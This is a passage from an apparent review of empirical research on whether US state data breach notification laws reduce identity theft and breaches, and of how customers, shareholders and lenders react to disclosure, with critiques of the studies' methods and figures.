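| 6.1 percent (published) | 17 percent | 31 percent | 51 percent |
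| 9.8 percent (high end of the draft's interval) | 28 percent | 49 percent | 82 percent |

The larger numbers in this table are hard to believe. Notification laws were a few years old at most, and fewer than 10 percent of the people in the ChoicePoint breach accepted the free credit monitoring they were offered. Consumers' precautions could hardly have halved theft from breaches, so most of the fall would have to come from better security at firms. Publicity around breaches may have led people to guard against other kinds of identity theft too, which would make the published figure easier to accept. If it did not, the true effect is probably nearer the low end of the interval.

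Two estimates of the money saved apply the percentage reduction differently. The published article applies 6.1 percent to all of the roughly 239,000 reports in an average year, at $6,383 each, and arrives at $93 million. Romanosky's post takes total losses of $40 billion, assumes that 20 percent come from breaches, and applies 6 percent only to that part, for a saving of $480 million. Applying 6 percent to the full $40 billion, which fits the regression, would give $2.4 billion. The article's estimate is small mainly because it counts only the victims who complained.

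### Spillover between states

The comparison understates a state law's effect if the law also protects people in other states. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study of 517 Secret Service cases in which 35 percent of the identity thefts crossed state lines.

They tried several ways of dealing with this. In one, they weighted each state's reports by its share of interstate commerce in 2002, and the estimate stayed at exactly 5.7 percent. But this weighting could not have changed the estimate, because each state's weight is the same in every period. Taking logarithms turns the weight into an added constant, which the state effect absorbs.

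A more informative test is whether a law has less effect once many other states have one, as it should if national firms have already adapted. There was no significant sign of this. In the 2008 draft, having laws in all neighbouring states rather than none was associated with about 3 more reports per 100,000 people, although protection spilling over the border should have meant fewer. Neither result rules out spillover. If most of it comes from national firms responding to California's law in 2003, it reached every state at once, and the period effects removed it from the estimate along with all other nationwide changes.

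Kesari suggests that spillover may explain why some late adopters gained little, and cites Texas and Florida as late adopters where reports rose. But Romanosky and colleagues list both states as adopting their first laws in 2005, in the first group after California.

### Comparisons with states that already had a law

States adopted the laws at different times, which creates a further problem that researchers mostly recognised after 2011. A regression with state and period effects compares new adopters both with states that have no law and with earlier adopters, whose own laws may still be changing the amount of theft.

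Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law cuts identity theft by 6 percent in its first year and then stops working. State A adopts it in 2005 and State B in 2006. In 2006 theft falls by 6 points in B and rises by 6 points in A, so when the two are compared, B's law appears to cut theft by 12 points, twice the true effect. Now suppose instead that the law cuts theft by 6 percent in its first year and 12 percent from the second. In 2006 theft falls by 6 points in both states, so B's law appears to have no effect. Kesari points out that in bad cases this problem can even reverse the sign of an estimate.

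It could matter a lot here, because only eight states had no law by the end of 2008, so a state adopting one in 2009 was compared mostly with earlier adopters. Whether the 6.1 percent is too high or too low depends on whether the laws' effect faded or grew.

Romanosky and colleagues found some evidence that the laws' effect on identity theft faded. Reports were 3.1 percent lower a year after adoption, while the estimated reductions at six and 18 months were smaller and not statistically significant. But these results are hard to interpret because of how the test was coded. Each of the three time markers covers only 5 percent of the observations, so the last one can't include everything after 18 months. Those later periods must have been included in the baseline with the periods before the law. If the laws kept working, they also lowered the baseline, and all three estimates understate the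 reduction.

Vaaler and Greenwood found that an early fall in breaches did not last, which also suggests that the effect fades. If so, 6.1 percent would be too high. Kesari reports that they found no effect on identity theft reports, but this null result has the same problem because they too used state and period effects.

### Breaches and identity theft across states

Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, rejected difference-in-differences because trends in breaches were not parallel across states and the estimates were very imprecise. Their estimate for reported breaches was compatible with anything from a fall of about a third after a law passed to a rise of about a half.

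They used a Bayesian multilevel model instead. A standard fixed-effects model estimates each state's constant separately, whereas a multilevel model assumes that the constants come from a common distribution and pulls each estimate part of the way towards the average. This makes the estimates more precise when data for individual states are noisy. The model does not remove the bias that would arise if states passed laws in response to something that also affected theft.

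The data cover 50 states from 2005 to 2017 and include 8,171 breaches from two public databases and about 3.9 million FTC identity theft reports. States with more breaches tended to have more thefts, with a correlation of 0.77. Most of that correlation comes from state size, since a large state like California has more of both than a small one like Wyoming. The correlation fell to 0.42 when thefts were counted per resident, and to 0.23 when breaches were also counted per firm. The share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, which is the square of the correlation, therefore fell from 59 percent to 5 percent.

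The correlation could be weak even if breaches often lead to identity theft. A breach at a national retailer exposes people in every state, so the number of breaches per local firm is a poor measure of how much of residents' data thieves have. The public databases also miss many breaches. In states where the attorney general publishes breach notices, the correlation with thefts per resident was 0.58 instead of 0.42.

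The model also estimates that reported breaches rose by about 11 percent (plus or minus 12 points) after a state passed a notification law, and by 28 percent (plus or minus 12 points) if the attorney general published the notices. The increase presumably reflects more disclosure rather than more break-ins. Bisogni and Asghari conclude that passing a law slightly reduces the rate of identity theft.

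### Which provisions went with fewer complaints

Kesari used annual FTC data from 2000 to 2020 and synthetic control to estimate which provisions of the laws affect identity theft. For each state that adopted a provision, the method builds an artificial comparison state from a weighted average of states that had not adopted it, with weights set so that the two identity theft rates match closely before adoption. The gap between the two rates after adoption is the estimated effect. Because states adopted at different times, Kesari used a version that balances a close match for each state against a close match on average. States that already have the provision never serve as a comparison, which avoids the main problem with the fixed-effects regressions.

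The last column below gives the direction Sullivan and Maniff found in an earlier regression study of data up to 2015, according to Kesari.

| Provision | Change in reports per 100,000 people | Change in percent | Sullivan and Maniff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any notification law | −4.50 | −5.6 | |
| Notice to a state regulator | −10.67 | −9.6 | Fewer |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.7 | Fewer |
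| Numeric deadline for notice | −7.88 | −9.3 | More |
| Individuals can sue | −3.66 | −3.4 | Fewer |
| Notice if encrypted data and its key are stolen | −15.65 | −11.5 | More |
| No harm exception | +5.15 | +4.9 | Fewer |

The estimate for having any law is close to that of Romanosky and colleagues. This somewhat supports their result because the method is different and the period is longer, but both studies rely on the same complaints.

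The estimates for individual provisions are much less certain. Synthetic control does not produce ordinary confidence intervals, so Kesari assigned adoption to random states and dates 500 times and compared the real estimate with the resulting distribution. The real estimate lay "close to the tail" of that distribution, which suggests more than noise, but Kesari gives no probability.

A few states also strongly influence the estimate. In the appendix, the estimated effect of requiring notice to a regulator is 10.1 percent, slightly higher than in the main text, but it drops to 5.97 percent without the poorly matched states. Arizona's estimated fall was more than 100 reports per 100,000 people. Arizona may stand out because it had the most identity theft, which a weighted average of other states can't easily match. Kesari's timeline also dates Arizona's requirement to August 2018, although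 the analysis was supposed to leave out states that added one after 2017.

Another difficulty is that states often change several rules at once. In Florida, notice to the regulator, notice to credit agencies and a numeric deadline all took effect on 1 July 2014. Kesari estimated the effect of each provision separately, and the list of control variables doesn't include the other provisions. The same fall in Florida's complaints can therefore be counted as an effect of all three. This means the percentages in the table can't be added together, and an effect attributed to one provision may be due to another.

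The result for harm exceptions is the most surprising, because it implies that identity theft goes up when firms have to disclose even breaches they consider harmless. It rests on very few states. The timeline lists eight jurisdictions without an exception, but Kesari excluded California for lack of earlier data, and the District of Columbia's rule dates only from 2020. In five of the other six (Georgia, Illinois, New York, Tennessee and Texas), the rule began with the state's first notification law, in 2005 or at the start of 2006. The estimate therefore combines the effect of having no exception with the effect of introducing notification. Extra notification letters may also have prompted extra complaints, though Kesari thinks the evidence for this is weak. The article's cost for this provision, $345 million, is also too high, because it matches a rise of 15.15 reports per 100,000 people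 rather than 5.15, which would cost about $117 million.

The evidence for deadlines is thin too. Only seven states in the timeline had a deadline before 2018, and the average match before adoption was worse than for any other provision. The evidence is therefore a weak basis for predicting what California's new 30-day limit will do.

The requirement to notify a regulator is the best supported of the individual provisions. Its estimated effect on identity theft stayed negative in all of Kesari's checks, and Sullivan and Maniff's estimate, from a different method, was also negative. How the requirement works is less clear. Kesari groups it with the provisions that help consumers protect themselves, but accepts that the method can't separate the mechanisms. The mechanism could just as well be deterrence, since an attorney general who learns of a breach can investigate and sue. In 2018, a group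 of attorneys general obtained $148 million from Uber over a breach.

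## Breaches and security practice before and after the laws

Identity theft complaints measure only indirectly whether firms protect data better. Counting breaches before and after a state passes a law is more direct, but the law itself raises the count by making firms disclose breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet. Recorded breaches can therefore rise while actual breaches fall.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
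|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches that happen | 100 | 80 | −20 percent |
| Share that becomes public | 40 percent | 60 percent | |
| Breaches on record | 40 | 48 | +20 percent |

The law in the example works well, but a difference-in-differences comparison with a state where nothing changed would make it appear to have raised breaches by 20 percent. A researcher needs the middle row to get from the last row to the first, and nobody has that data. Bisogni and Asghari estimate that recorded breaches rose by 28 percent where the attorney general published notices, which suggests that the distortion can be large.

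Recorded breaches can also fall while real ones stay the same, if heavy penalties lead firms to monitor less or conceal more. A drop in recorded breaches therefore does not prove that security improved, although most notification laws seem more likely to increase disclosure than to reduce it.

### Breach counts by state

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) uses the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database, which draws on state agencies, the federal health department and news reports. The database held more than 9,000 breaches by January 2022. Vaaler and Greenwood totaled the breaches and exposed records in each state and the District of Columbia for each year from 2005 to 2019, which gave 765 observations. Their regressions have the same basic form as those of Romanosky and colleagues, with state and year effects.

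They found no significant effect on either outcome. The number of recorded breaches fell by an estimated 4 percent after a law. The number of exposed records rose by an estimated 16 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 71 percent to a rise of 356 percent, so that estimate is close to useless. The intervals for the number of breaches are narrower. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's coefficients and standard errors.

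| Law or breaches examined | Change in recorded breaches (percent) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any notification law | −4 | −24 to +21 |
| Law that lets individuals sue | +12 | −42 to +119 |
| Law triggered by access to data | −13 | −30 to +8 |
| Law requiring notice to the attorney general | +2 | −25 to +39 |
| Breaches with an outside cause, such as hacking | 0 | −26 to +35 |
| Breaches with an inside cause, such as employee error | +11 | −18 to +49 |
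| Without companies in the S&P 500 | −5 | −24 to +19 |
| Allowing for other state data security laws | −7 | −28 to +20 |
| 2005–2010 only | +8 | −15 to +39 |

The intervals around Vaaler and Greenwood's estimates are too wide to show that the laws have no effect worth caring about, which is what they claim by calling their results "precisely estimated nulls". Most rows of the table are compatible with a one-fifth cut in breaches, which would be a considerable success.

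The claim of precision depends on a generous definition of "negligible" as any effect below 36 percent of a standard deviation. By that definition, an 82 percent fall in exposed records would be negligible. For the number of breaches, the threshold is 6.75 a year, more than half the state average of roughly 12. The test also compares this threshold, which is a count, with a coefficient measured in logarithms. On that scale, an effect would have to multiply breaches by about 850 to exceed the threshold, so almost any effect would have counted as negligible.

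The data also make an effect hard to find. The database starts in 2005, two years after California's law took effect, so it can't show what the first and most influential law did. About a dozen states had a law by the end of 2005, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

Fourteen states also began publishing breach notices during the period, usually some years after they passed a law. Year effects were expected to reduce this problem, but they remove only nationwide changes, and a new public list in Indiana raises the count only for Indiana. Dropping the breaches that came from attorneys general was a better check, and it again showed no significant effect.

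They also looked separately at health care breaches, where many of the records come from the federal health department and so depend less on state law. Federal reporting of health breaches began only in September 2009, when 45 states already had a notification law, so this does little to get around the visibility problem.

The database often assigns a breach to the firm's home state, although the law that applies depends on where the victims live. For example, it might count all 147 million records in the 2017 Equifax breach under Georgia, where the company is based. Leaving out S&P 500 companies removes the most obvious cases, but many smaller companies also sell nationwide.

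A simpler problem may be that Vaaler and Greenwood date some laws too late. They list Florida's law under 2014, Connecticut's and Vermont's under 2012, and Texas's under 2009. Romanosky and colleagues date the first laws in Florida and Texas to 2005, and count Connecticut and Vermont among the states that had one by the end of 2009. The later dates appear to be those of revisions. If the regressions use them, Florida was in the comparison group for nine years while it had a law in force, which would pull the estimate towards zero.

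The estimates also rely heavily on comparisons with states that had already adopted a law, which can bias a result when the effect changes over time. According to the paper's own breakdown, these comparisons carry about 85 percent of the weight in the estimate for exposed records. The other 15 percent compares new adopters with states that had no law yet, and it implies a 78 percent fall in exposed records. That figure is probably mostly noise, because a newer method that avoids the problem showed no clear fall either. Neither check was available for the number of breaches.

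### Whether the fall in identity theft faded

Vaaler and Greenwood also examined identity theft complaints to the FTC. They estimated that the laws cut complaints by 5.1 percent in 2005–2010 (interval 1.1 to 8.9 percent), close to the earlier estimate by Romanosky and colleagues. For 2005–2019, the estimated fall was 3.1 percent and no longer significant (interval from an 8.2 percent fall to a 2.4 percent rise). They concluded that the laws had done little in the longer term to reduce the misuse of data.

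Their explanation is that identity theft changed in the 2010s. Thieves carried out larger and more sophisticated frauds and traded stolen identities on the dark web, a part of the internet reached through anonymising software. Social media also gave them new places to find personal details. A letter from one breached company might protect people less when a thief could get the same details elsewhere.

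This explanation is plausible, but the effect may not have changed. The estimate for the early years lies well inside the interval for the whole period, so the two results are compatible with a constant effect of about 5 percent. The paper also includes estimates by the number of years since a state's law, compared with the year of the law and the year before it, and these get larger over time.

| Years after the law | Change in identity theft complaints (percent) | 95 percent interval |
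|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.2 | −7.1 to +0.8 |
| 3 | −4.1 | −11.3 to +3.7 |
| 5 | −7.4 | −17.5 to +3.9 |
| 10 | −9.4 | −30 to +17 |

The later estimates lose significance because they become much less precise, not because they shrink, so they are only weak evidence that an early benefit wore off. They also don't show that the laws became more effective, since early and late adopters could have slowly diverged for some other reason. If the effect did grow, the average for 2005–2019 is probably too close to zero.

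The estimate for breaches in 2005–2010 is an 8 percent rise, so it shows no early benefit that could later have faded, although its interval is wide enough to include a moderate fall. Taken at face value, fewer identity thefts without fewer breaches would suggest that the laws worked through the precaution channel. The visibility problem weakens this inference, because real breaches may have fallen while recorded ones did not.

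### Reasons the laws might not deter breaches

Vaaler and Greenwood suggest that notification laws add little to the costs firms would face anyway. A 2013 hack of the retailer Target affected an estimated 70 million customers and cost the company between $248 million and $2.2 billion. A substantial share of that went to banks, finance companies and payment networks, which would probably have learned of the breach about as quickly without a notification law.

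Smaller breaches are different because, without the laws, many customers would never have heard of them. For these breaches, the authors think the laws mostly shift costs to consumers, who may respond by paying for credit monitoring. The firm then has little more reason than before to prevent the next breach.

They had also hoped to find a market in which customers could compare how well firms protect data. By mid-2021, only 19 of the 51 jurisdictions published an archive of breaches. At least seven of those archives had no entry for a breach at Volkswagen and Audi in America that exposed the details of more than three million people. Indiana's entry was a single line with the date of the notice and the number of people affected. North Dakota published the letter to customers and a letter from the company's lawyers describing the breach and the company's response.

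Few people could judge a company's security from such records, which weakens the case for the learning channel as well as for the market the paper envisions. The paper proposes a single federal law with uniform standards, larger penalties and perhaps a public grade for each firm's response. These proposals don't follow directly from the regressions. The paper doesn't test whether breaches fell further in states with better archives, and its main estimates are so noisy that such a test would probably have been inconclusive.

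### Studies that follow individual firms

Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, reached the opposite conclusion. They also relied on staggered adoption, but tracked breaches by firm rather than by state. Firms had significantly fewer breaches after a notification law took effect, and both external attacks and breaches that originated within the firm declined.

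The fall was larger among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data, held more intangible and digital assets, or operated where privacy protection was stricter, which is roughly what deterrence would predict. A restaurant chain that stores few customer records, for example, has less to fear from having to disclose a breach than a company whose business is customer data.

Kim, Wang and Wu also found that firms under a notification law were more likely to appoint executives specialising in information technology and to fix weaknesses in IT-related internal controls. This is arguably better evidence than the breach counts, because a breach may stay secret where no law requires notification, whereas researchers can observe a new executive either way. Firms also have to spend on changes of this kind if the laws are to work as a deterrent.

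A possible complication is that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law on financial reporting, also put pressure on listed companies to fix their controls. The act applied nationwide, but it could still have created a difference between states if the companies it affected most were concentrated in the early-adopting states.

In *Fool Me Twice?*, Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) used data up to 2016 to test whether the terms of a state's law affected how often organisations that had already had one recorded breach had another. Provisions that made breaches more costly were associated with up to 50 percent fewer later breaches. Later breaches were rare, at about 3.6 a year for every 100 organisations, so halving them would prevent fewer than two a year.

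The study compares each organisation with itself over time, so its estimates for particular provisions depend on organisations whose state changed its rules after their first breach. It also can't show whether a law prevents first breaches, which are the large majority. Undisclosed breaches are a problem here too. A firm that has paid for one disclosure knows what the next would cost, and a right to sue gives it a stronger reason both to prevent a second breach and to conceal one.

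An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?* (Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2017), measured the time between breaches at the same organisation from 2010 to 2016. Its preliminary results showed a shorter gap in states that had a notification law or required notice to the attorney general. This could easily be misread as evidence that the laws caused organisations to suffer their next breach sooner.

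The data barely support the result for having a law at all. Of the 267 repeat breaches, 99.3 percent happened in states with a law, which leaves about two in states without one. The result for requiring notice to the attorney general is based on more data. States with that requirement had 70 percent of the repeat breaches but only 57 percent of all breaches. Better records could easily explain this difference, since a second breach is more likely to reach the database if the firm must report it to a public official.

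### Why the state and firm results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from which organisations the researchers counted. Medical organisations (32.5 percent), government (11.9 percent), education (9.6 percent) and non-profits (2.1 percent) together accounted for 56 percent of recorded breaches in the 2010–2016 data that Buckman and colleagues used. A law that works by threatening a company's sales and share price has little influence on a county office or a public school.

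If breaches at other businesses fell by 10 percent and those elsewhere did not change, total breaches would fall by about 4 percent. This matches Vaaler and Greenwood's estimate for any notification law, but a fall of that size could not be distinguished from zero in their data. A modest increase in disclosure would hide it completely.

The breaches covered by the two kinds of study may also differ in visibility. Without a notification law, a breach at a small clinic probably stays unknown, whereas one at a large company has some chance of reaching the press. A new law then adds more small breaches to the records than large ones. This would bias state totals upwards, while counts for big companies would change less. The firm-level evidence on internal controls presumably comes from listed companies, because they must publish such weaknesses. The difference in visibility could therefore explain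 some of the gap.

The firm-level result is harder to reconcile with the way researchers match firms to laws, which is by home state. A large company that already had to follow California's law gained fairly few new obligations when its home state passed one in, say, 2007. A large fall in breaches at that point would be surprising, unless the home state's attorney general and courts matter far more to a company than those elsewhere. Smaller firms with local customers would have more reason to react, but they are less likely to be publicly listed.

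The two findings could both be true. Vaaler and Greenwood can't rule out a fall of up to 24 percent across all organisations, which leaves room for a real effect among data-heavy companies. The next step would be to run both analyses on the same organisations, using the correct date for each state's first law and assigning laws by where customers live. If the fall appeared only among data-heavy companies, the difference in samples would probably explain why the findings differ.

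Even then, the visibility problem would remain. Solving it would require records of breaches that don't depend on firms' own disclosure, such as stolen databases offered for sale. These records would have to date from the years when states were still adopting laws, and they may not exist. For now, a modest fall in breaches among companies with a lot of customer data seems somewhat more likely than no effect, mainly because of the changes in executives and controls.

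### Web server updates after California's law

Researchers can measure security precautions instead of counting breaches. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured how out of date firms' web server software was in a given month. A web server delivers a website's pages and usually sends its own name and version along with them. Murciano-Goroff used years of these messages saved by the Internet Archive, a non-profit that keeps copies of websites.

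Murciano-Goroff collected the web server software versions used by 213,810 US companies with more than 50 employees from 2000 to 2018. The measure is the number of months since the release of the version a company was running. Old versions often contain known security flaws, but updating takes work because a new version can break the existing website. A firm that worries more about a breach should therefore update sooner.

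Murciano-Goroff tested California's law on a much smaller group of businesses, because a national company outside California might also have had to comply with it. The group includes only businesses that sell locally, such as restaurants, grocery stores and health care providers, and excludes those in the three states bordering California. This matches firms to laws more accurately than the breach studies do. The main estimate covers 14,259 websites running Apache, a free web server that did not install updates automatically.

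After the law, Californian firms ran software about ten days (0.33 months) newer than they otherwise would have, a 1.7 percent improvement on the average age of 19.4 months. The 95 percent interval runs from about two to 18 days. The estimate rises to between 1.9 and 2.7 percent, depending on what one assumes about firms that hide their version number. Before the law, Californian firms' software was already 1.4 months newer than that of firms elsewhere, a gap about four times the estimated effect.

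Ten days is very little. In July 2002, news of a serious flaw in Apache led many firms to update at once, which sharply lowered the average age of their software. Murciano-Goroff excluded the months before that drop to avoid confusing its effect with the law's. This was sensible, but it leaves at most a year of data before the law took effect in July 2003, and only about two months before the governor signed it.

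The estimate also depends on a single state, so it would include the effect of anything else that changed in California in those years, such as the supply of technical staff after the dot-com crash. The standard errors allow for correlation among firms in the same state, but with only one state affected by the law, they probably still understate the uncertainty.

Murciano-Goroff concludes that larger firms responded most. The published coefficients imply an improvement of about 1.5 months at firms with 250 or more employees and 0.49 months at smaller ones. These can't both be right, because the improvement across all firms was only 0.33 months, less than either. The numbers would fit if the extra term for large firms had the opposite sign and about 15 percent of the Californian firms were that large. All three versions of the paper's estimate imply the same 15 percent, so a sign error seems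 likely.

If so, smaller firms did the updating, and larger firms' software ended up about half a month older than it would otherwise have been. That would go against the idea that firms with more to lose react more strongly. High-traffic websites did improve more than others, but only by a few days.

Firms using Microsoft's web server showed no significant change. This is weak evidence, because the software disclosed only its major version, so the data could not show whether a firm had installed security patches on time.

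Software updates matter here only if they prevent breaches. Murciano-Goroff tested this using about 172,600 Apache websites from 2005 to 2018, of which 423 had a recorded hack. Sites with older software were more likely to have a recorded hack, after controlling for industry, number of employees and web traffic. Murciano-Goroff reports that the odds rise 18.5 percent with each extra month of software age, but the regression uses the logarithm of age, so the odds rise by that much when the age is multiplied by about 2.7. Doubling the age raises the odds by about 12 percent.

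Together, the two results imply that software that is 1.7 percent newer would lower the odds of a recorded hack by about 0.3 percent, which is too small an effect for any study of breach counts to detect. This estimate is rough because firms that neglect updates probably neglect other precautions too, so newer software may not be what prevents the hacks. Still, it suggests that if California's law prevented many breaches, it did so mostly by means other than newer software.

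Notification laws may have led some organizations to encrypt more data. Murciano-Goroff describes a 2011 study in which Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that hospitals encrypted more patient data in states with these laws. Encryption protects patients and usually exempts the hospital from disclosing a breach, whereas updating a web server brings no such exemption. Interviews with security officers cover more kinds of precautions, but they can't provide a before-and-after comparison across thousands of firms.

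Firms can also spend money to reduce the harm they suffer from disclosure. *Data Breach Disclosure Laws and Social Responsibility Initiatives* hypothesizes that companies respond to the laws by spending more on social responsibility, because a good reputation works like insurance when a breach becomes public. Firms would then be responding to the harm from disclosure, as deterrence assumes, but without making customers' data any safer.

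## How customers, investors and lenders respond to disclosure

Firms will spend money to avoid disclosure only if they expect disclosure to hurt them. Customers could leave, investors could sell their shares, and lenders could charge more. The evidence is weakest for customers, the people notification laws were written to inform.

### Customers after the Home Depot breach

In 2014 hackers stole about 56 million payment card numbers from Home Depot, the largest US home improvement chain, by installing malware on its store registers. The journalist Brian Krebs broke the story on 2 September. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined whether sales fell after the news. It used debit card purchases processed by one large bank at 302 stores in five states over 20 weeks, nine of them before the news.

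The breach affected every Home Depot store at once, so Hydari and colleagues had no unaffected stores to use for comparison. They instead compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 stores farther away. Angry customers could switch more easily where a Lowe's was close, so sales should have fallen more at those stores.

They found no such difference. The estimated effect on sales was zero, and the standard error implies a 95 percent interval from a 16 percent fall to a 19 percent rise. The estimate for store visits is more precise, with an interval from about a 5 percent fall to a 7 percent rise. Replacing the three-mile cutoff with any distance from one to six miles made no significant difference.

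This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Home Depot had revenue of about $83 billion that year, so a 3 percent loss would have been $2.5 billion, and the study could easily have missed a fall of that size. The comparison would also miss any drop in spending that was the same at all stores. And many of the supposed local monopolies had competition nearby. By the paper's own counts, 62 of the 114 comparison stores had a Lowe's between three and six miles away, which is a short drive for a purchase as large as a new kitchen.

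A study of one retailer also can't show how customers respond to other kinds of breach. US law makes banks bear most of the cost of unauthorised card charges, so a Home Depot customer had little to lose by coming back. Someone whose health insurer leaks medical records might respond differently. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Janakiraman and colleagues of another retailer, where customers did spend less through the sales channel that hackers had breached. But they moved some of their spending to the retailer's other channel, and the effect faded over time.

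Business customers may be less forgiving. *Do Banks Price Firms' Data Breaches?* (Huang and Wang, 2021) found that breached companies became 3.4 percentage points more likely to lose a major customer, defined as one important enough to be named in their accounts, though this result was only marginally significant. Their market share growth also fell by 3.4 points relative to similar companies without a breach. These results suggest that customers sometimes react, but there is little sign of the mass departures that would make a retailer fear disclosure.

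### Share prices on the day of the news

Researchers usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, use this to predict the return on the day of the announcement, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. For example, if a share that normally moves one for one with the market rises 0.4 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, the news cost shareholders 0.6 percent, assuming nothing else affected the share that day.

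In an early event study of privacy breaches, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang found that companies' market value fell by about 0.6 percent, and that the fall was short-lived. *Strategic news bundling and privacy breach disclosures*, which covers breaches from 2005 to 2014, puts the average fall at 0.27 percent. For a company worth $10 billion, these falls would be about $60 million and $27 million.

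Share prices may react only slightly to breaches partly because firms time good news to offset them. In the 2005–2014 data, firms released more good news than usual on the day a breach became public, and each extra positive report was associated with a return 0.47 percentage points higher. A single extra report could therefore more than offset the average fall. Presumably, though, the good news would have raised the share price on another day. If so, releasing it with the breach makes the cost of the breach harder to see but doesn't reduce it. Disclosure laws still lowered returns after controlling for these news releases.

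Firms can also announce a breach when the press is busy with other news. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Sebastian Schuetz and Jens Foerderer compared the timing of US breach announcements from 2008 to 2018 with how busy the news was, which they measured from the *Wall Street Journal*. They found that firms timed announcements to coincide with other big news. According to a summary of the study, *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022), they estimate that this cuts the median loss of market value from $347 million to $85 million.

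These dollar figures are hard to reconcile with an average fall of 0.27 percent, because $347 million is 0.27 percent of a company worth about $129 billion. Either the companies were very large or their shares fell by much more. It's also unclear why disclosing on a busy news day should reduce the loss for long, since investors who miss the news can read about it later. Still, a firm that can choose its day has some control over how far its shares fall. Deadlines such as California's 30 days limit that choice, but a month usually contains at least one busy news day.

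Some of the fall in share price may come before the announcement, or long after it. Boasiako and Keefe (2021), in *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, cite one study that found opportunistic insider trading in the months before breaches became public, and another in which breached companies' shares did 3.5 percent worse than expected over a year. That shortfall is much larger than the one-day estimates, but many other things can move a share price over a year.

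### Bank loans

Lenders seem to react more strongly than shareholders. Huang and Wang studied 1,081 bank loans to US listed companies from 2003 to 2016. They matched 139 companies that had a breach between 2005 and 2014 with similar companies that had none, and compared how their loan terms changed.

| Loan term | Change in the year after the breach | Change from the second year on |
|---|---|---|
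| Interest spread | +22 percent | +4 percent, not significant |
| Share of loans requiring collateral | +11 points | +10 points |
| Covenants per loan | +0.78, marginally significant | +0.83 |

The spread is the interest a company pays above a benchmark rate, and covenants are promises to the lender, such as a limit on debt. A 22 percent increase in the average spread before the breach is about 0.4 percentage points, or $3.7 million a year on an average loan of $923 million. The regression uses logarithms, so the exact increase is nearer 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 49 percent.

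Binfare (2020) estimates from breaches between 2005 and 2015 that breached companies paid spreads 15 to 20 percent larger, and describes the effect as persistent. Huang and Wang's estimate for later years doesn't rule this out, since its interval runs from a 10 percent fall to a 20 percent rise. Even if the effect on new loans fades, a company that borrows in the first year may keep paying the higher rate for years. Over 55 months, the average length of a loan in Huang and Wang's sample, the extra interest would come to about $17 million.

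Huang and Wang also tested whether notification laws made lenders react more strongly. Among breached companies, spreads rose by about a fifth more and loans gained 1.2 more covenants if the company's home state had a law in force when the breach happened. Collateral did not differ. Huang and Wang suggest that mandatory notices draw banks' attention and add costs of their own.

This comparison is less convincing than the main result. Most states had a law by 2008, so the breaches with a law in force are mostly later ones, and lenders may have learned to take breaches more seriously over time regardless of the laws. The paper also dates the Texas and Florida laws several years too late, as Vaaler and Greenwood do, so it probably classifies some breaches as having no law in force when there was one.

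Lenders may charge companies for the risk of a breach before one occurs. The University of Western Australia's *Data breach laws drive up private debt costs* (2024) describes a study, led by Nishant Agarwal, which found that the laws themselves raised companies' borrowing costs because lenders allowed for the possible costs of a future disclosure, such as lawsuits. The increase was smaller for companies that invested in security.

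That last result matters most for deterrence, because the incentive to protect data comes from careless companies paying more than careful ones. If lenders charged every company 0.1 points more after a law passed, no company would have a new reason to protect its data.

### Cash set aside for a breach

Boasiako and Keefe examined whether the laws led companies to hold more cash. They used the states' staggered adoption of the laws and 56,646 yearly observations of US listed companies from 1997 to 2015, excluding financial firms and utilities. After a company's home state passed a law, its cash rose by 0.76 percent of its assets, which is 3.8 percent of the average cash holding. A company with $1 billion in assets would hold an extra $7.6 million.

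The increase came from financially constrained companies, those that were small, young or paid low dividends. This makes sense if the cash is a substitute for insurance, because a small company, unlike a large one, may be unable to borrow after a breach. The result held up without California and without the financial crisis years, and it disappeared when the authors assigned the laws to states at random, as it should if the laws caused the increase. However, the regressions include state and period effects, so they share the problem of using earlier adopters as a comparison group.

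The extra cash suggests that managers expect disclosure to be expensive, which is one of the conditions for deterrence. But the cash pays for the consequences of a breach and doesn't prevent one. A small company that sets aside $7.6 million could have spent some of it on security.

Companies that actually had a breach held even more cash, by 3 percent of assets. They also raised less money from investors and lenders and cut spending on equipment and acquisitions. These estimates compare breached companies with others in the same industry and year, so hackers' preference for certain kinds of company could explain part of the gap. Reweighting the other companies to resemble the breached ones gave a similar result for cash.

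Lower investment is an unintended harm if companies give up useful projects, but it may also be a sensible response to a new risk that insurance covers badly. Boasiako and Keefe point out that no cyber insurance policy pays for lost reputation, which leaves companies to insure themselves.

### Patents and profits

The largest reported effects concern innovation. Fedyk, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *Data Innovation Complementarity and Firm Growth*, used about 60,000 yearly observations of listed US companies. They separated companies whose data security inventors also worked on other patents from those whose inventors rarely did. They propose that a notification law pushes a company to work on data security, and that the engineers who do this work then apply what they learn to the company's products.

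Two to five years after a law, companies in the first group had about 20 more patents a year, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Fedyk and colleagues describe this as a rise of 115.6 percent relative to the mean. Other companies had one or two fewer, a fall of up to 11.6 percent that was not statistically significant under one of the paper's two sets of assumptions. Profits in the first group rose by as much as 4 percent of assets.

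The 115.6 percent figure is misleading because it is measured against the mean for all companies, and more than three quarters of the observations have no patents. Companies with specialist security inventors surely patent far more than average, so their percentage increase must be much smaller. The paper's introduction gives the effect as 20 patents, but its results section gives it as around 10.

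The grouping also mixes cause with result. Fedyk and colleagues update it every year, so a company can enter the first group because of patents it filed after the law, and it then stays there.

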